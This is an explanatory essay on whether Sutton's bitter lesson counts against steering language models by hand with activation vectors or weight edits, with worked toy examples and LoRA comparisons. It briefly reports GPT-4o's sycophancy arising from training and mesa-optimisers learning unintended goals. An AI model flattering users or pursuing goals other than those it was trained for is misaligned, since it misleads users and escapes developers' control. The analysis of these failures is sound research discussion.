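# Hand-designed model interventions and the bitter lesson

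## The bitter lesson and the ways to change a trained model

The bitter lesson is Rich Sutton's claim that, over the long run of artificial intelligence (AI) research, general methods that exploit growing computation end up far ahead of methods that build in human knowledge. He made this argument in a two-page essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). General methods, such as search and learning, keep improving as computation and data grow, without anyone adding new knowledge of the task. Sutton works on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and he received the 2024 Turing Award.

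More recently, some researchers have begun changing trained language models by hand, either by adding a vector of their choosing to a model's internal activations or by rewriting a few of its weights. This appears to use human judgement where learning could be used instead, but people dispute whether Sutton's lesson counts against it.

### Sutton's argument

Sutton attributes this to the cost of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Most researchers work as if the computation available to them will stay constant, in which case building in expert knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it pull ahead. Sutton grants that building in knowledge and using more computation need not conflict in principle. He thinks they do in practice because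 time spent on one is taken from the other, researchers grow attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make it less able to use more computation.

He gives four cases. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. In Go, researchers first tried to use human knowledge to avoid search, but success came some twenty years after chess, from large-scale search and self-play, in which a program learns to judge positions by playing against itself. In speech recognition, a 1970s competition sponsored by the American defence research agency DARPA compared programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract with statistical models that did much more computation. The statistical models won, and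 deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and more on computation. In computer vision, researchers once looked for edges, generalised cylinders or other features of their own design, but neural networks that learn from images replaced these methods.

This is Sutton's own account, and he picked the cases to illustrate the lesson without looking for any that went the other way. The cases also still involve some human design. He notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image, and certain assumptions about invariance, all of which people chose.

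Sutton draws a pattern from these cases. Researchers build knowledge into their systems, which always helps in the short term and pleases the researchers. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from someone who scaled up search or learning instead. A hand-built method that beats a learned one this year is therefore what Sutton would predict. It would count against the lesson only if it kept its lead as data, computation and model size grew.

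He closes by arguing that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents to build into AI systems. They should build in only methods that let a system find such things for itself. He wants AI systems that can discover as people do, and he thinks building in what people have already discovered makes it harder to see how discovery works. None of his four cases involves changing a network after training, so applying the lesson to such changes extends it beyond his examples.

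### Weights and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from those before it. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design made of many layers stacked one after another. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back:

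new vector = old vector + what the layer computes from the old vector

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers that alternate with them work on each token separately. The stream is a running sum and does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them removes it. The same is true of a vector that a researcher adds, which makes the residual stream a convenient place to intervene.

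A layer's weights are the entries of the matrices it multiplies by. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the model computes inside its layers while processing a particular input, so they differ from one token to the next. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways of adapting a trained model by what each one modifies. Prompting modifies the input, fine-tuning modifies the weights, and steering modifies the activations. Weight editing also modifies the weights, but without ordinary training.

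### Four ways to get a shorter answer

Suppose a developer wants a wordy model to give shorter answers. The easiest thing to try is a prompt, an instruction in the text the model receives. A person has to choose the words of the prompt and, if it sets a limit, the number. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from April 2026 involving Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, was wordy, so engineers added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) asking for at most 25 words between actions and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. After release, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, found a 3% drop on one of them, and removed the line four days after shipping it. The drop is a side effect,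 an unintended change in the model's behaviour or ability, and every method in this section can have side effects.

Fine-tuning is further training on chosen data or rewards. To make a model's answers shorter, a developer might collect questions paired with good short answers, or set up a reward that favours answers that are both correct and short. The developer also decides how long to train and how large each step should be. An optimisation procedure then works out which small change to each weight makes the wanted answers more probable, and repeats this many times, so nobody has to decide where in the network brevity is located. Much of the work on brevity concerns reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) list several training schemes for shortening that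 chain, including distillation, in which a model learns to imitate concise reasoning, and reinforcement learning that cuts the reasoning down. They object to how much computation these schemes need. Ostermann and colleagues add that full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, risks making a model forget what it could do before.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes fine-tuning much cheaper. It leaves each original weight matrix W alone and learns a change to it in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

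W′ = W + BA

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8, so B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows. Together they hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than the full matrix. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that it trains 10,000 times fewer numbers than full fine-tuning for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and uses about a third of the memory. A person who uses LoRA picks the rank and the matrices to adapt, as well as the data or reward, and optimisation finds A and B.

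Steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. The usual method is to add a fixed steering vector, scaled by a number called the steering strength, to the residual stream at some layer. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering usually needs less data than conventional fine-tuning and takes little compute to apply. It is also easy to undo, since one only has to stop adding the vector.

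The vector has to come from somewhere, and the simplest recipe is difference-in-means. Collect examples that have the wanted property and examples that lack it, run the model on all of them, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (average activation on concise examples) − (average activation on wordy examples)

A toy model with only two dimensions makes the arithmetic visible. Say three concise examples give the activations (1, 4), (3, 4) and (2, 7), whose average is (2, 5). Three wordy ones give (4, 1), (6, 3) and (5, 2), with an average of (5, 2). Then

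v = (2, 5) − (5, 2) = (−3, 3)

Now the model is writing an answer, and at the current token its activation is (4, 3), which is nearer the wordy average. With a steering strength of 0.5 the new activation is

(4, 3) + 0.5 × (−3, 3) = (2.5, 4.5)

and this lies close to the concise average. Later layers carry on from there, as though the model had arrived at that point by itself. A strength of 4 would give (−8, 15), a place far from all six examples, and there is no reason to expect sensible text from layers that never met such an input in training.

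Azizi and colleagues applied this recipe to brevity. They took 50 questions from sets of mathematics problems. For each question, they had the target model write its usual long chain of thought and had another model, GPT-4o, write a terse one made mostly of formulas. They ran both through the target model, recorded the activation at the last token, averaged the differences and added the resulting vector at every step of generation. They report that this shortened an 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning by 67.43% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with no loss of accuracy. They also report a 50.7% reduction for a 32-billion-parameter model on harder problems. The paired chains differ in more than length, though, since one model wrote all the long ones and another wrote all the short ones. A difference of means picks up every consistent difference between the two sets, including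 unintended ones.

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem with contrastive activation addition (CAA), now a standard steering method. CAA uses pairs of prompts that contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. One letter stands for the target behaviour, such as flattering the user, and the other for its opposite. Because the prompts in each pair differ so little, averaging over many pairs should isolate the behaviour better. The team still had to choose a layer and a strength. They tried every layer, and in the 7-billion-parameter model the effect was largest at and around layer 13. They kept the strength within a limited range because larger multipliers made the text worse. Azizi and colleagues replaced the trial and error over strength with a formula that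 caps how far steering may shift the model's predictions, although a person still has to set the cap.

Even a well-chosen vector makes the same change to a model's activations whether or not an answer needs shortening. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) built a direction for brevity by editing text descriptions of a model's activations at the points where it was about to double-check its work. Adding that direction at paragraph breaks shortened a small model's output on GSM8K by 45.8% and lowered its accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points at every model size in the study. Some of the checking had been useful, and the fixed direction reduced useful and unnecessary checks alike.

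A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is another source of vectors. Researchers train this separate network to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction. In two dimensions, a dictionary might hold the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The activation (−3, 4) is 5 times the third direction, so one feature describes it, whereas the ordinary axes need two numbers. People or other models look at the texts on which a feature is active and, where they can, label it in words. If a feature is active on clipped, formula-heavy prose, a developer who wants brevity could add its direction to the residual stream. Training produces the dictionary, but the developer uses the labels to choose a feature and decides how strongly to add it.

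Weight editing computes a change to selected weights directly, without running ordinary training. It is usually used to change one stored fact, such as the city in which a landmark stands. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used it to change behaviour, including the length of a model's reasoning. The method starts with difference-in-means vectors, one for each attention layer and each MLP layer. It then scores the attention heads and individual neurons in those layers by how closely each one's average output lines up with the vector. It makes small weight changes that amplify the heads and neurons that line up well and suppress those that point the opposite way, and it leaves the rest alone. A person picks the examples, the kinds of part open to change, and two settings that govern how large the edits are and how many parts they touch, and a formula then determines the edits. The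 edited model runs like any other, with no vector to add. *Steer2Edit* reports that, at equal accuracy, the method shortened reasoning 12.2% more than the best steering method in its comparison. *ThinkEdit* (2025) used weight edits for the opposite problem, reasoning that was too short.

Steering and weight editing are hand-designed to the extent that a person chooses the target, location, direction or strength of the change. An intervention on the activations is learned when optimisation on data finds its direction or strength. Difference-in-means is a borderline case because it computes the direction from data, but does so by averaging over examples that a person selected rather than searching for the most effective vector.

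### The objection

In late October 2025 Nina Panickssery, the first author of the CAA paper, raised the objection against her own line of work on LessWrong, a discussion forum that many AI researchers read. She wrote that papers on steering made her cringe slightly at the naivety of the idea, though she also suggested a reason to continue. Her objection was to steering as a way to control models in production, whether for safety or for something like writing style, and not to its use in experiments on how models work. Developers have already trained the model once and could train it again with better data or a different reward. She asked why they would adjust some activations or weights by hand instead: "Why not just directly train for the final behavior you want"?

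## The arguments on whether the lesson applies

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument behind Panickssery's question looks like this:

1. Over the long run, general methods that use more computation beat methods that build in human knowledge.
2. Steering and weight editing build in human guesses. A person decides which examples show the behaviour, where in the network to intervene and how strongly.
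3. Each new behaviour needs those decisions again, and the hours people can give to them do not grow with computing power.
4. Developers can train for the same behaviour directly, and training improves with more data and computation.
5. So training will overtake hand-designed control, and effort spent on refining such control is mostly wasted.

Panickssery gave a short version of this argument and then argued partly against it. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, reports a broader version aimed at all interpretability research (the study of what happens inside trained models, from which steering grew). According to this version, proposals that draw on interpretability are highly customised systems full of human knowledge that will lose to simple systems that scale.

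The claim that each behaviour needs its own tuning has good support. Ostermann and colleagues, who favour steering, concede that people who use it still rely on custom code and manual tuning. Some of that work can be automated, though. The CAA team searched every layer, and search is one of the two kinds of method that Sutton recommends. But the search is small. A model with 32 layers and ten candidate strengths has only 320 settings for one vector, and once a computer has tried them all, more computation finds nothing better. A search over directions or weights takes longer to exhaust.

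The premise about training is weaker than it seems, because people also produce the better data and reward functions. The conclusion is about the long run. Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, so a developer who needs a fix this month can accept the argument and still use a steering vector.

### Three readings of the lesson

The strength of the argument depends on how one reads the lesson. Sutton's two-page essay can be read in at least three ways: as a forecast about performance, as advice on research strategy, or as a claim about who should do the designing.

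As a forecast, the lesson is that a method that scales will eventually score higher than one that doesn't. Sutton is less certain of this than many who quote him. In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether the lesson would still hold after human-level AI arrives. Sutton called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and added that it need not hold for the next 70 years. The past 70 years of work on chess, Go, speech and vision are a reason to favour training over steering vectors, but they don't guarantee that training will do better. Testing the forecast requires measuring both methods as they scale, rather than comparing how much human judgement goes into each today.

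Some people take the forecast further, to mean that scale is all anyone needs. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, calls this the "hard" reading and doubts that many language researchers hold it. Sutton does not hold it either. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he said that AI needs fancy algorithms, provided they scale with computation. Patel's follow-up, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, similarly interprets the lesson as favoring the techniques that use computation most effectively and scalably, rather than those that use the most. A steering method can therefore be intricate, or use little computation, and still be consistent with the lesson.

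As advice, the lesson is about where researchers should put their time. Patel asked why one could not start from a language model and add learning from experience later. Sutton answered, as the essay does, that nothing in principle makes this bad but that in practice people get locked into the approach they started with. He added that he was speculating about the reason. The advice therefore rests on how researchers tend to behave. It would apply to a field that organised itself around hand-made steering vectors, but it hardly applies to a laboratory where two people spend three months on them while hundreds work on training, because that laboratory is not locked into the approach.

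The claim about design is stricter. Sutton writes in the essay that the search for good approximations "should be by our methods, not by us". In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, he described his aim as an agent that learns from experience and whose mind contains nothing specific to the world (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026). The agent would form its own abstractions while running, so engineers would not have to supply them in advance. On this reading, a hand-picked vector is objectionable even if it works well, because a person found what the system should have found.

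### What people put into training

The critic's own alternative is also most vulnerable when the lesson is read as a claim about design, because people supply much of what goes into training. About a week after the essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *A Better Lesson* that learning moves human ingenuity elsewhere but doesn't remove it. He thought that without the convolution people built into vision networks, a network would have to learn for itself that an object can appear anywhere in the frame, which would take many orders of magnitude more computation.

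Brooks also described a network for self-driving cars that misclassified a stop sign with bits of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People do not make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can judge a surface's colour under varying light. Training on far more labelled images might fix the network, but Brooks argues that labelling builds in human knowledge just as much as designing a stage that corrects for colour does. His "better lesson" is to count everything a solution requires, including human work and energy. He also warned that slowing progress in chips and rising power use would make relying on ever more computation impractical. That warning has not come true yet, since developers have gone on to train language models with vastly more computation, but his argument for counting everything a solution requires does not depend on it.

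Rogers makes the same complaint about language models. The essay is about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system, which leaves what she calls a loophole for knowledge that enters through the data. A chess or Go program can generate as many games as it needs, but people have to write the texts that language models learn from. In slides from March 2026, Rogers (2026) accepts that a model can generate examples that teach the format of a summary, but says the facts have to keep coming from people. She also describes developers who select training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks. She thinks they now gather hundreds of examples of each pattern, whereas an earlier generation wrote hundreds of patterns by hand.

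Sutton largely agrees about language models. He told Patel that they use massive computation and also build in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case of the lesson. He told Sequoia Capital that they are both a positive and a negative example, because they allowed enormous scaling but the finite internet will eventually hold them back. The Tech reports that he was milder in the lecture, saying that we will have to see whether something supersedes them. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience, so he now has a commercial stake in this long-held view.

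On the same podcast, Javed was asked whether synthetic data, meaning training data that a program generates, escapes the limits of human text. He replied by asking who would produce it if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on holiday. This is a useful test for any way of changing a model. If the interpretability researchers went on holiday, nobody would make new steering vectors. Training for new behaviours would also stop if the people who write reward functions and choose fine-tuning data went too, though a training run already under way would continue to improve the model until it had learned what it could from the data.

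The following table sets out what people do in each method and what they leave to optimisation.

| Method | What a person supplies | What optimisation has learned |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The wording and any examples in it | Nothing new; earlier training determines how the model responds |
| Difference-in-means | Two sets of examples, the layer and the steering strength | The activations that go into the averages, but not the direction itself |
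| SAE features | The dictionary's size and other settings, the choice of feature, the steering strength | The dictionary of directions |
| Trained vectors | Examples or a score to optimise, the layer, often a limit on strength | The direction, and usually its length |
| Fine-tuning | Data or a reward, and the training settings | The change to each weight |

In every row, a person decides what counts as the wanted behaviour. The rows differ in how much the person must also decide about how the network should produce it, which is very little with fine-tuning and a lot with difference-in-means. A trained vector is closer to fine-tuning than its name suggests. Prompting also does poorly by this measure, since a person writes every word, yet few people treat the bitter lesson as a reason to stop writing prompts. This is surely partly because prompts are easy to write and better models follow them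 better. Experiments are needed to show whether steering has a similar advantage.

### Concepts the model has already learned

Panickssery began her answer to her own question with the computation already used in training, which gives a model a rich set of internal concepts. A change that a developer wants may correspond closely to one of these concepts, even when nobody knows in advance which text or training data would produce it. In such cases, she concluded, the cleanest way to change the behaviour is to express the change in the model's own concepts.

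If she is right, the person who adds a vector is choosing among things that training found. The chess programmers contributed much more when they wrote down what they knew about the game, so the claim about design is much weaker here. The argument doesn't weaken the forecast, because even if a larger model may have better concepts, it doesn't follow that people get better at finding them as models grow.

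Prompting is an obvious alternative. A prompt that asks for concise answers also uses what the model has learned about brevity, and nobody has to look for a layer. Panickssery's reply works only if there are cases in which a model has a useful concept that people cannot call up with words or examples. Her post did not give one. Such cases may well exist, but the argument is weak if they are rare.

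A commenter on the post raised the narrower doubt that the reply seems to fit vectors from contrasting prompts less well than it fits steering with SAE features. Training an SAE is an attempt to find the model's own concepts, whereas a researcher who writes contrasting prompts starts from a concept of their own and writes examples of it. Panickssery partly agreed, but thought it possible that a vector from contrasting prompts comes closer to a natural feature than training on the same prompts would, because it has "fewer degrees of freedom with the correct inductive bias" (a built-in preference for some solutions over others). She said she would have to check whether anyone had studied this.

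Her suggestion is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose there are 50 pairs of prompts and the model's activations have 4,096 dimensions. Even the rank-8 LoRA described earlier has 65,536 numbers to adjust, and full fine-tuning has billions. With so few examples, many different settings of those numbers fit the data, and some of them fit it by picking up quirks of the wording. Difference-in-means has nothing to adjust. The examples determine the 4,096 numbers of the vector completely, so it cannot bend itself to fit a quirk in one pair. (Another commenter in the thread described a steering vector as an oddly built LoRA of rank 1.)

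This helps only if a direction is the right thing to look for. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Ostermann and colleagues rely on a weaker version, that the structure is close enough to linear, often enough, for steering to work. Even then, a lack of freedom protects only against accidents in single examples, not against a consistent mistake in how someone wrote them.

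An SAE may find the model's concepts without a person naming them first, but a person still chooses which feature to use. If the feature's label is wrong or too broad, the developer adds a concept that the model learned but nobody wanted. Both sources of vectors therefore depend on human judgement, either before the computation, when someone writes contrasting prompts, or after it, when someone chooses an SAE feature.

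### Getting what one trained for

Another reply in the thread was that developers do not always get what they train for. Even if a developer trains directly for the final behaviour, more than one internal goal can produce that behaviour on the training examples, and the model may learn a goal that leads to different behaviour elsewhere. The commenter put this in terms of mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that pursue goals of their own, and thought Panickssery's objection made more sense for abilities than for safety.

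If a developer rewards answers that are short and correct, the model might learn to be brief on all questions, or it might learn to be brief only on questions like those in the training set and give long answers to the rest. Both behaviors get the same scores in training.

Even Sutton lends this some support. He told Patel that gradient descent, the procedure by which nearly all neural networks learn, finds a solution to the problems it is trained on. Where there are many solutions, he said, nothing in the algorithm favours those that carry over well to new cases. When models do carry over well, he credits the researchers, who keep adjusting things until it works, so on his account the supposedly general method relies on a lot of human labour.

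In their 2026 position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues extend the point to failures that persist or worsen as models grow, such as hallucination (confident false statements), bias, and vulnerability to inputs designed to cause errors. They take this as a sign that the faults lie in how developers currently build models, not in a lack of capacity. They argue that behavioural tests can detect such a failure, but looking inside the model can suggest why it happens and what might fix it.

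But the best-known recent case supports the opposite view. In 2025 OpenAI's model GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them far too readily. Potts treats this as a real problem that emerged from training. He says that people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and that the company fixed it by improving the system prompt and the training done after the main run. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals gave a warning or contributed to the fix. Potts works on interpretability and wanted a success story, so he is conceding a point against his own interest.

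A steering vector has the same weakness, because it is also made from a set of examples and may capture something other than what its maker intended. The commenter's argument best supports having some check on a model other than its behaviour in training. This is a reason to research models' internals, so it bears on the advice about strategy. It is a much weaker reason to think that a vector would control the model better than further training would.

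### Insight that goes into general methods

Potts answers the argument from the bitter lesson by denying that work informed by interpretability has to be highly customised. His example is positional encoding, the way a transformer receives information about the order of its tokens. Early schemes used absolute positions, with a separate signal for the first token, the second, and so on. A version that learns one vector for each of 2,048 positions has no vector for position 2,049. Potts writes that researchers who studied transformers and their learned representations identified the limits of absolute schemes. Making those schemes bigger would not have been enough, and the researchers found others that scaled better and helped make very long inputs possible.

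This example shows that looking inside models can lead to more general methods, which training can then build on, as well as to special-purpose fixes. Orgad and colleagues report a similar case, in which the discovery of induction heads influenced the design of Mamba, an architecture that processes text without attention. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. A reader who takes the lesson as advice on strategy should therefore allow some time for interpretability.

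These examples give little support to steering, because they involve changing a design and then training a model with it, not changing a trained model by hand. Convolution was also a design change of this kind, and Sutton was willing to tolerate it. Potts also defines interpretability so broadly that most good engineering of neural networks would qualify. He describes the work on positional encodings as "guided by interpretability in a broad sense", and elsewhere includes ad hoc analysis that draws on intuition.

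### Putting the computation into the tools

Another response to the lesson is to accept it and use computation for the work that people now do by hand. Goodfire's February 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, makes this argument about training. Goodfire has an obvious interest in the conclusion, because the company was founded to develop and apply interpretability and announced a new round of investment that same month.

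Goodfire starts from the premise that a training example teaches a model many things at once, some of them unwanted. For example, a model that learns mathematics from text written in the style of a pirate also learns to talk like a pirate. Goodfire wants to use interpretability to see what each example would teach and then keep only some of it. In the essay, the company denies that this means writing networks by hand or building in human rules of thumb. It argues that general methods that use computation win, that backpropagation (the calculation of how each weight contributed to an error) is the most general part of training a network, and that Goodfire is putting more computation into backpropagation, "in the form of intelligence".

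Whether the method can grow with computation depends on where that intelligence comes from. If people inspect what each example teaches and decide what to keep, the method grows only as fast as the staff. Goodfire also describes a language model that would make these decisions according to a written constitution, which could remove that limit. The tools for seeing what an example teaches would have to improve as well. Goodfire acknowledges that its whole approach depends on them, that current ones such as SAEs miss some of the structure in a model's representations, and that researchers still need to find out how the techniques behave as models get larger. The "dramatically better return to scale" that Goodfire promises is an expectation. The essay therefore gives a reasonable answer to the claim about design, but its answer to the forecast is still unproven. It also defends intervening during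 training, which is quite different from adding a vector to a finished model.

Jacob Steinhardt goes further in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* and proposes training the interpreter itself. An AI assistant trains on a large amount of data for a task it could do well only by learning something important about another model's insides, such as predicting the result of an intervention or finding neurons whose removal turns a behaviour off. The assistant is designed so that what it learns takes a form people can read, for instance by passing its answer through a short list of concepts, as in a system called Predictive Concept Decoders. Steinhardt writes, as a matter of taste, that this approach "feels most aligned with the bitter lesson".

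The bitter lesson fits this case better than Rogers claims. He distinguishes Go from learning from human text, and this task is more like Go because the training data are a model's activations and outputs, which a computer can generate on demand. People still choose the task and the form of the answers, but they no longer choose the features.

In this reply, Steinhardt concedes most of the original objection. If the right response to the bitter lesson is to train an interpreter, then the lesson was a fair criticism of interpreting and steering models by hand. Steinhardt also supposes that, with enough data and a large enough assistant, the incentive to predict well should lead to a complete understanding of the model. But the assistant could instead learn shortcuts that predict the common cases and fail on the rare ones, which are often the cases people most want to know about. Even if the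 assistant explains the model well, a person or another system still has to turn the explanation into an intervention.

### Standards other than long-run performance

All of these replies accept that the contest is about which method performs best in the end. Ostermann and colleagues question that, though they do not discuss Sutton. They define adaptation as any systematic method that reliably changes a model's behaviour to meet new requirements. Steering can do this, so it belongs in the same category as fine-tuning and prompting, and people should compare all of them by the same standards. They propose eight:

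- Reliability: the behaviour stays stable over repeated trials and similar inputs.
- Generalisation: the change carries over to situations that were absent when someone made it.
- Specificity: the method changes its target and leaves other behaviour alone.
- Compute efficiency: the method costs little to set up and to run.
- Data efficiency: it works with few or noisy examples.
- Composability: several changes can work together without interfering.
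- Usability: people can easily apply and evaluate it.
- Reversibility: people can undo or adjust it without lasting effects on the model.

In their review of earlier work, they rate full fine-tuning as reliable but resource-intensive, with a risk that the model loses earlier abilities. They rate prompting as light on resources but sensitive to phrasing, and steering as specific, efficient and reversible, but with weaker guarantees about the model's overall behaviour. They found too little work on steering's usability to judge it. They recommend changing the weights when a change should be permanent and apply broadly, and steering when it should be temporary or depend on the context.

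This reply weakens the objection in a way the others do not, because someone can fully accept the forecast and still prefer steering for a short-term job. A hospital that wants a model to behave differently for one afternoon cannot wait ten years for a better method, and steering is quick to apply and easy to remove. The strength of the reply depends on how often such jobs come up and whether steering is the best tool for them.

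The case is weaker on that second point. Prompts are just as easy to remove, and so is a LoRA adapter kept separate from the original weights. Ostermann and colleagues themselves describe all methods that leave the base model intact as easy to reverse. Steering's high rating for specificity, or leaving other behaviour alone, is also in doubt, because they list unintended effects on other concepts as an open problem. They base their ratings on a qualitative reading of published results and call the ratings "indicative rather than definitive". None of the eight standards measures whether a method improves as data, computation and models grow, so a method could meet all of them today and still lose in the way that Sutton describes.

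Orgad and colleagues make a similar case for what they call surgical interventions. Retraining a flawed model is expensive and may introduce new faults, so a small targeted change could be a cheaper way to fix a bug or respond to a new kind of failure. They admit that this is "not yet fully practical". They also complain that interpretability researchers too often compare their methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve". They want to know, for example, whether steering with SAE features improves a model's refusals more than a targeted prompt or a small LoRA adapter.

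## What the mathematics shows

Steering a model is mathematically similar to training it, so asking why developers do one when they could do the other overstates the difference between them. A steering vector does the same thing as the bias term, a small part of an ordinary trained layer. The methods differ mainly in how many numbers they can change and how those numbers are chosen.

### A steering vector is a change of bias

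Steering turns an activation h into

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. Much of a transformer consists of steps that multiply an input x by a weight matrix W and add a fixed vector c, called the bias:

h = Wx + c

Substituting this into the first line gives

h′ = Wx + (c + αv)

which is the same step with a different bias. Take the vector (−3, 3) from the brevity example, a strength of 0.5 and a bias of (1, 0). The new bias is (1, 0) + (−1.5, 1.5) = (−0.5, 1.5). A developer who saved those two numbers in the model's file could delete the steering code and get exactly the same outputs. Training sets biases along with the other weights, so it could in principle have produced the same numbers. Many recent models have no biases, which amounts to c = 0, and steering then supplies one.

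Whether adding a vector is equivalent to adding a bias to a layer's last matrix depends on where the vector is added. Gemma 2 models rescale the output of every attention and MLP layer (Gemma Team, *Gemma 2*, 2024). A vector added to the residual stream acts as a bias after this rescaling, so it is not the same as a bias on the layer's last matrix. The equivalence also requires adding the vector at every token. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds its vector at only a few tokens of the prompt, which a plain bias cannot reproduce because it applies at every token.

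### What a rank-1 LoRA does differently

At rank 1, the two thin matrices B and A in a LoRA shrink to a single column a and a single row b, and the layer's output changes by

a(b·x)

The dot product b·x multiplies the matching entries of b and x and adds the results into one number. A rank-1 LoRA therefore always pushes along a, but the size of the push depends on the input and can be zero or negative. Steering pushes along v by the same amount for every input. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) describes a rank-1 LoRA as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. A higher-rank LoRA adds up several such terms.

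The LessWrong commenter who called a steering vector an oddly built LoRA of rank 1 accounted for this difference. The commenter wrote that language models have some directions along which activations are very large and nearly the same for every input. If b lies along such a direction, b·x hardly varies, so the LoRA adds almost the same vector every time.

Suppose a layer takes in three numbers, the third of which is always close to 100, and puts out two. Let a = (−3, 3), the direction for brevity, and compare two choices of b:

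| Input x | Added with b = (0.5, 0, 0) | Added with b = (0, 0, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, 100) | 1 × a = (−3, 3) | 1.00 × a = (−3, 3) |
| (−3, 4, 97) | −1.5 × a = (4.5, −4.5) | 0.97 × a = (−2.91, 2.91) |
| (0, 5, 103) | 0 × a = (0, 0) | 1.03 × a = (−3.09, 3.09) |

With the first b, the LoRA shortens one answer, lengthens another and does not change the third. With the second b, it acts as a steering vector to within 3%. The commenter estimated a variation of about 6% in real models, and pointed out that one could write such a LoRA directly into the weights without training it.

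The general rule comes from splitting x into its average μ and its departure from that average:

a(b·x) = a(b·μ) + a(b·(x − μ))

The first term on the right is a constant, so it is a steering vector. The second is everything a steering vector leaves out, and it is small when activations barely vary along b.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a few activations that were as much as 100,000 times larger than others, stayed largely constant whatever the input, and worked as biases. But in LLaMA2-7B they appeared in only two coordinates, and only at the starting token and the first full stop or line break. The commenter's trick needs a direction that is steady at every token, and a LoRA that relied on these activations in LLaMA2-7B would have a large effect at those tokens and almost none elsewhere.

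Ordinary training can also produce a nearly constant push without anyone aiming for it. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on several tasks, such as choosing the risky option in made-up scenarios, using a rank-64 LoRA on one matrix. They recorded the vector that the LoRA added at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage. Almost all of these vectors lay along nearly the same line, though the LoRA could have used up to 64 directions. The team then used that direction as a fixed steering vector. On a task about disguised functions, this vector performed almost as well as the LoRA in early layers, but its results varied more and it generalised less well.

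In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of extraction into a general method. They measure how a layer's activations begin to change as the strength of a LoRA rises from zero, then average this initial change over many inputs to get a steering vector. Treating the LoRA's effect as linear introduces an error whose bound grows with the square of the strength. Averaging introduces another, whose bound grows with how widely the inputs differ and how sharply the LoRA's effect changes between them. Steering can therefore copy a LoRA well when the change is small and similar for every input.

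Some methods lie between plain steering and a rank-1 change. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) learn a fixed direction and multiply it by max(0, w·h + k), where h is the activation and w and k are learned. Setting w to zero and k to 1 gives plain steering, while removing the maximum and k gives a rank-1 change. They chose this form because prompts change activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, which a constant vector cannot imitate.

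### One formula for three methods

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put steering, LoRA and local weight fine-tuning (ordinary training of one chosen part of a model) into a single formula:

new output = (W + m₁ΔW)x + (c + m₂Δc)

Here ΔW is the change to the matrix, Δc is the change to the bias, and m₁ and m₂ are strengths. Local weight fine-tuning can change both the matrix and the bias. LoRA changes only the matrix, with ΔW = BA, and steering changes only the bias. The strengths also let a user turn a trained LoRA up or down like a steering vector.

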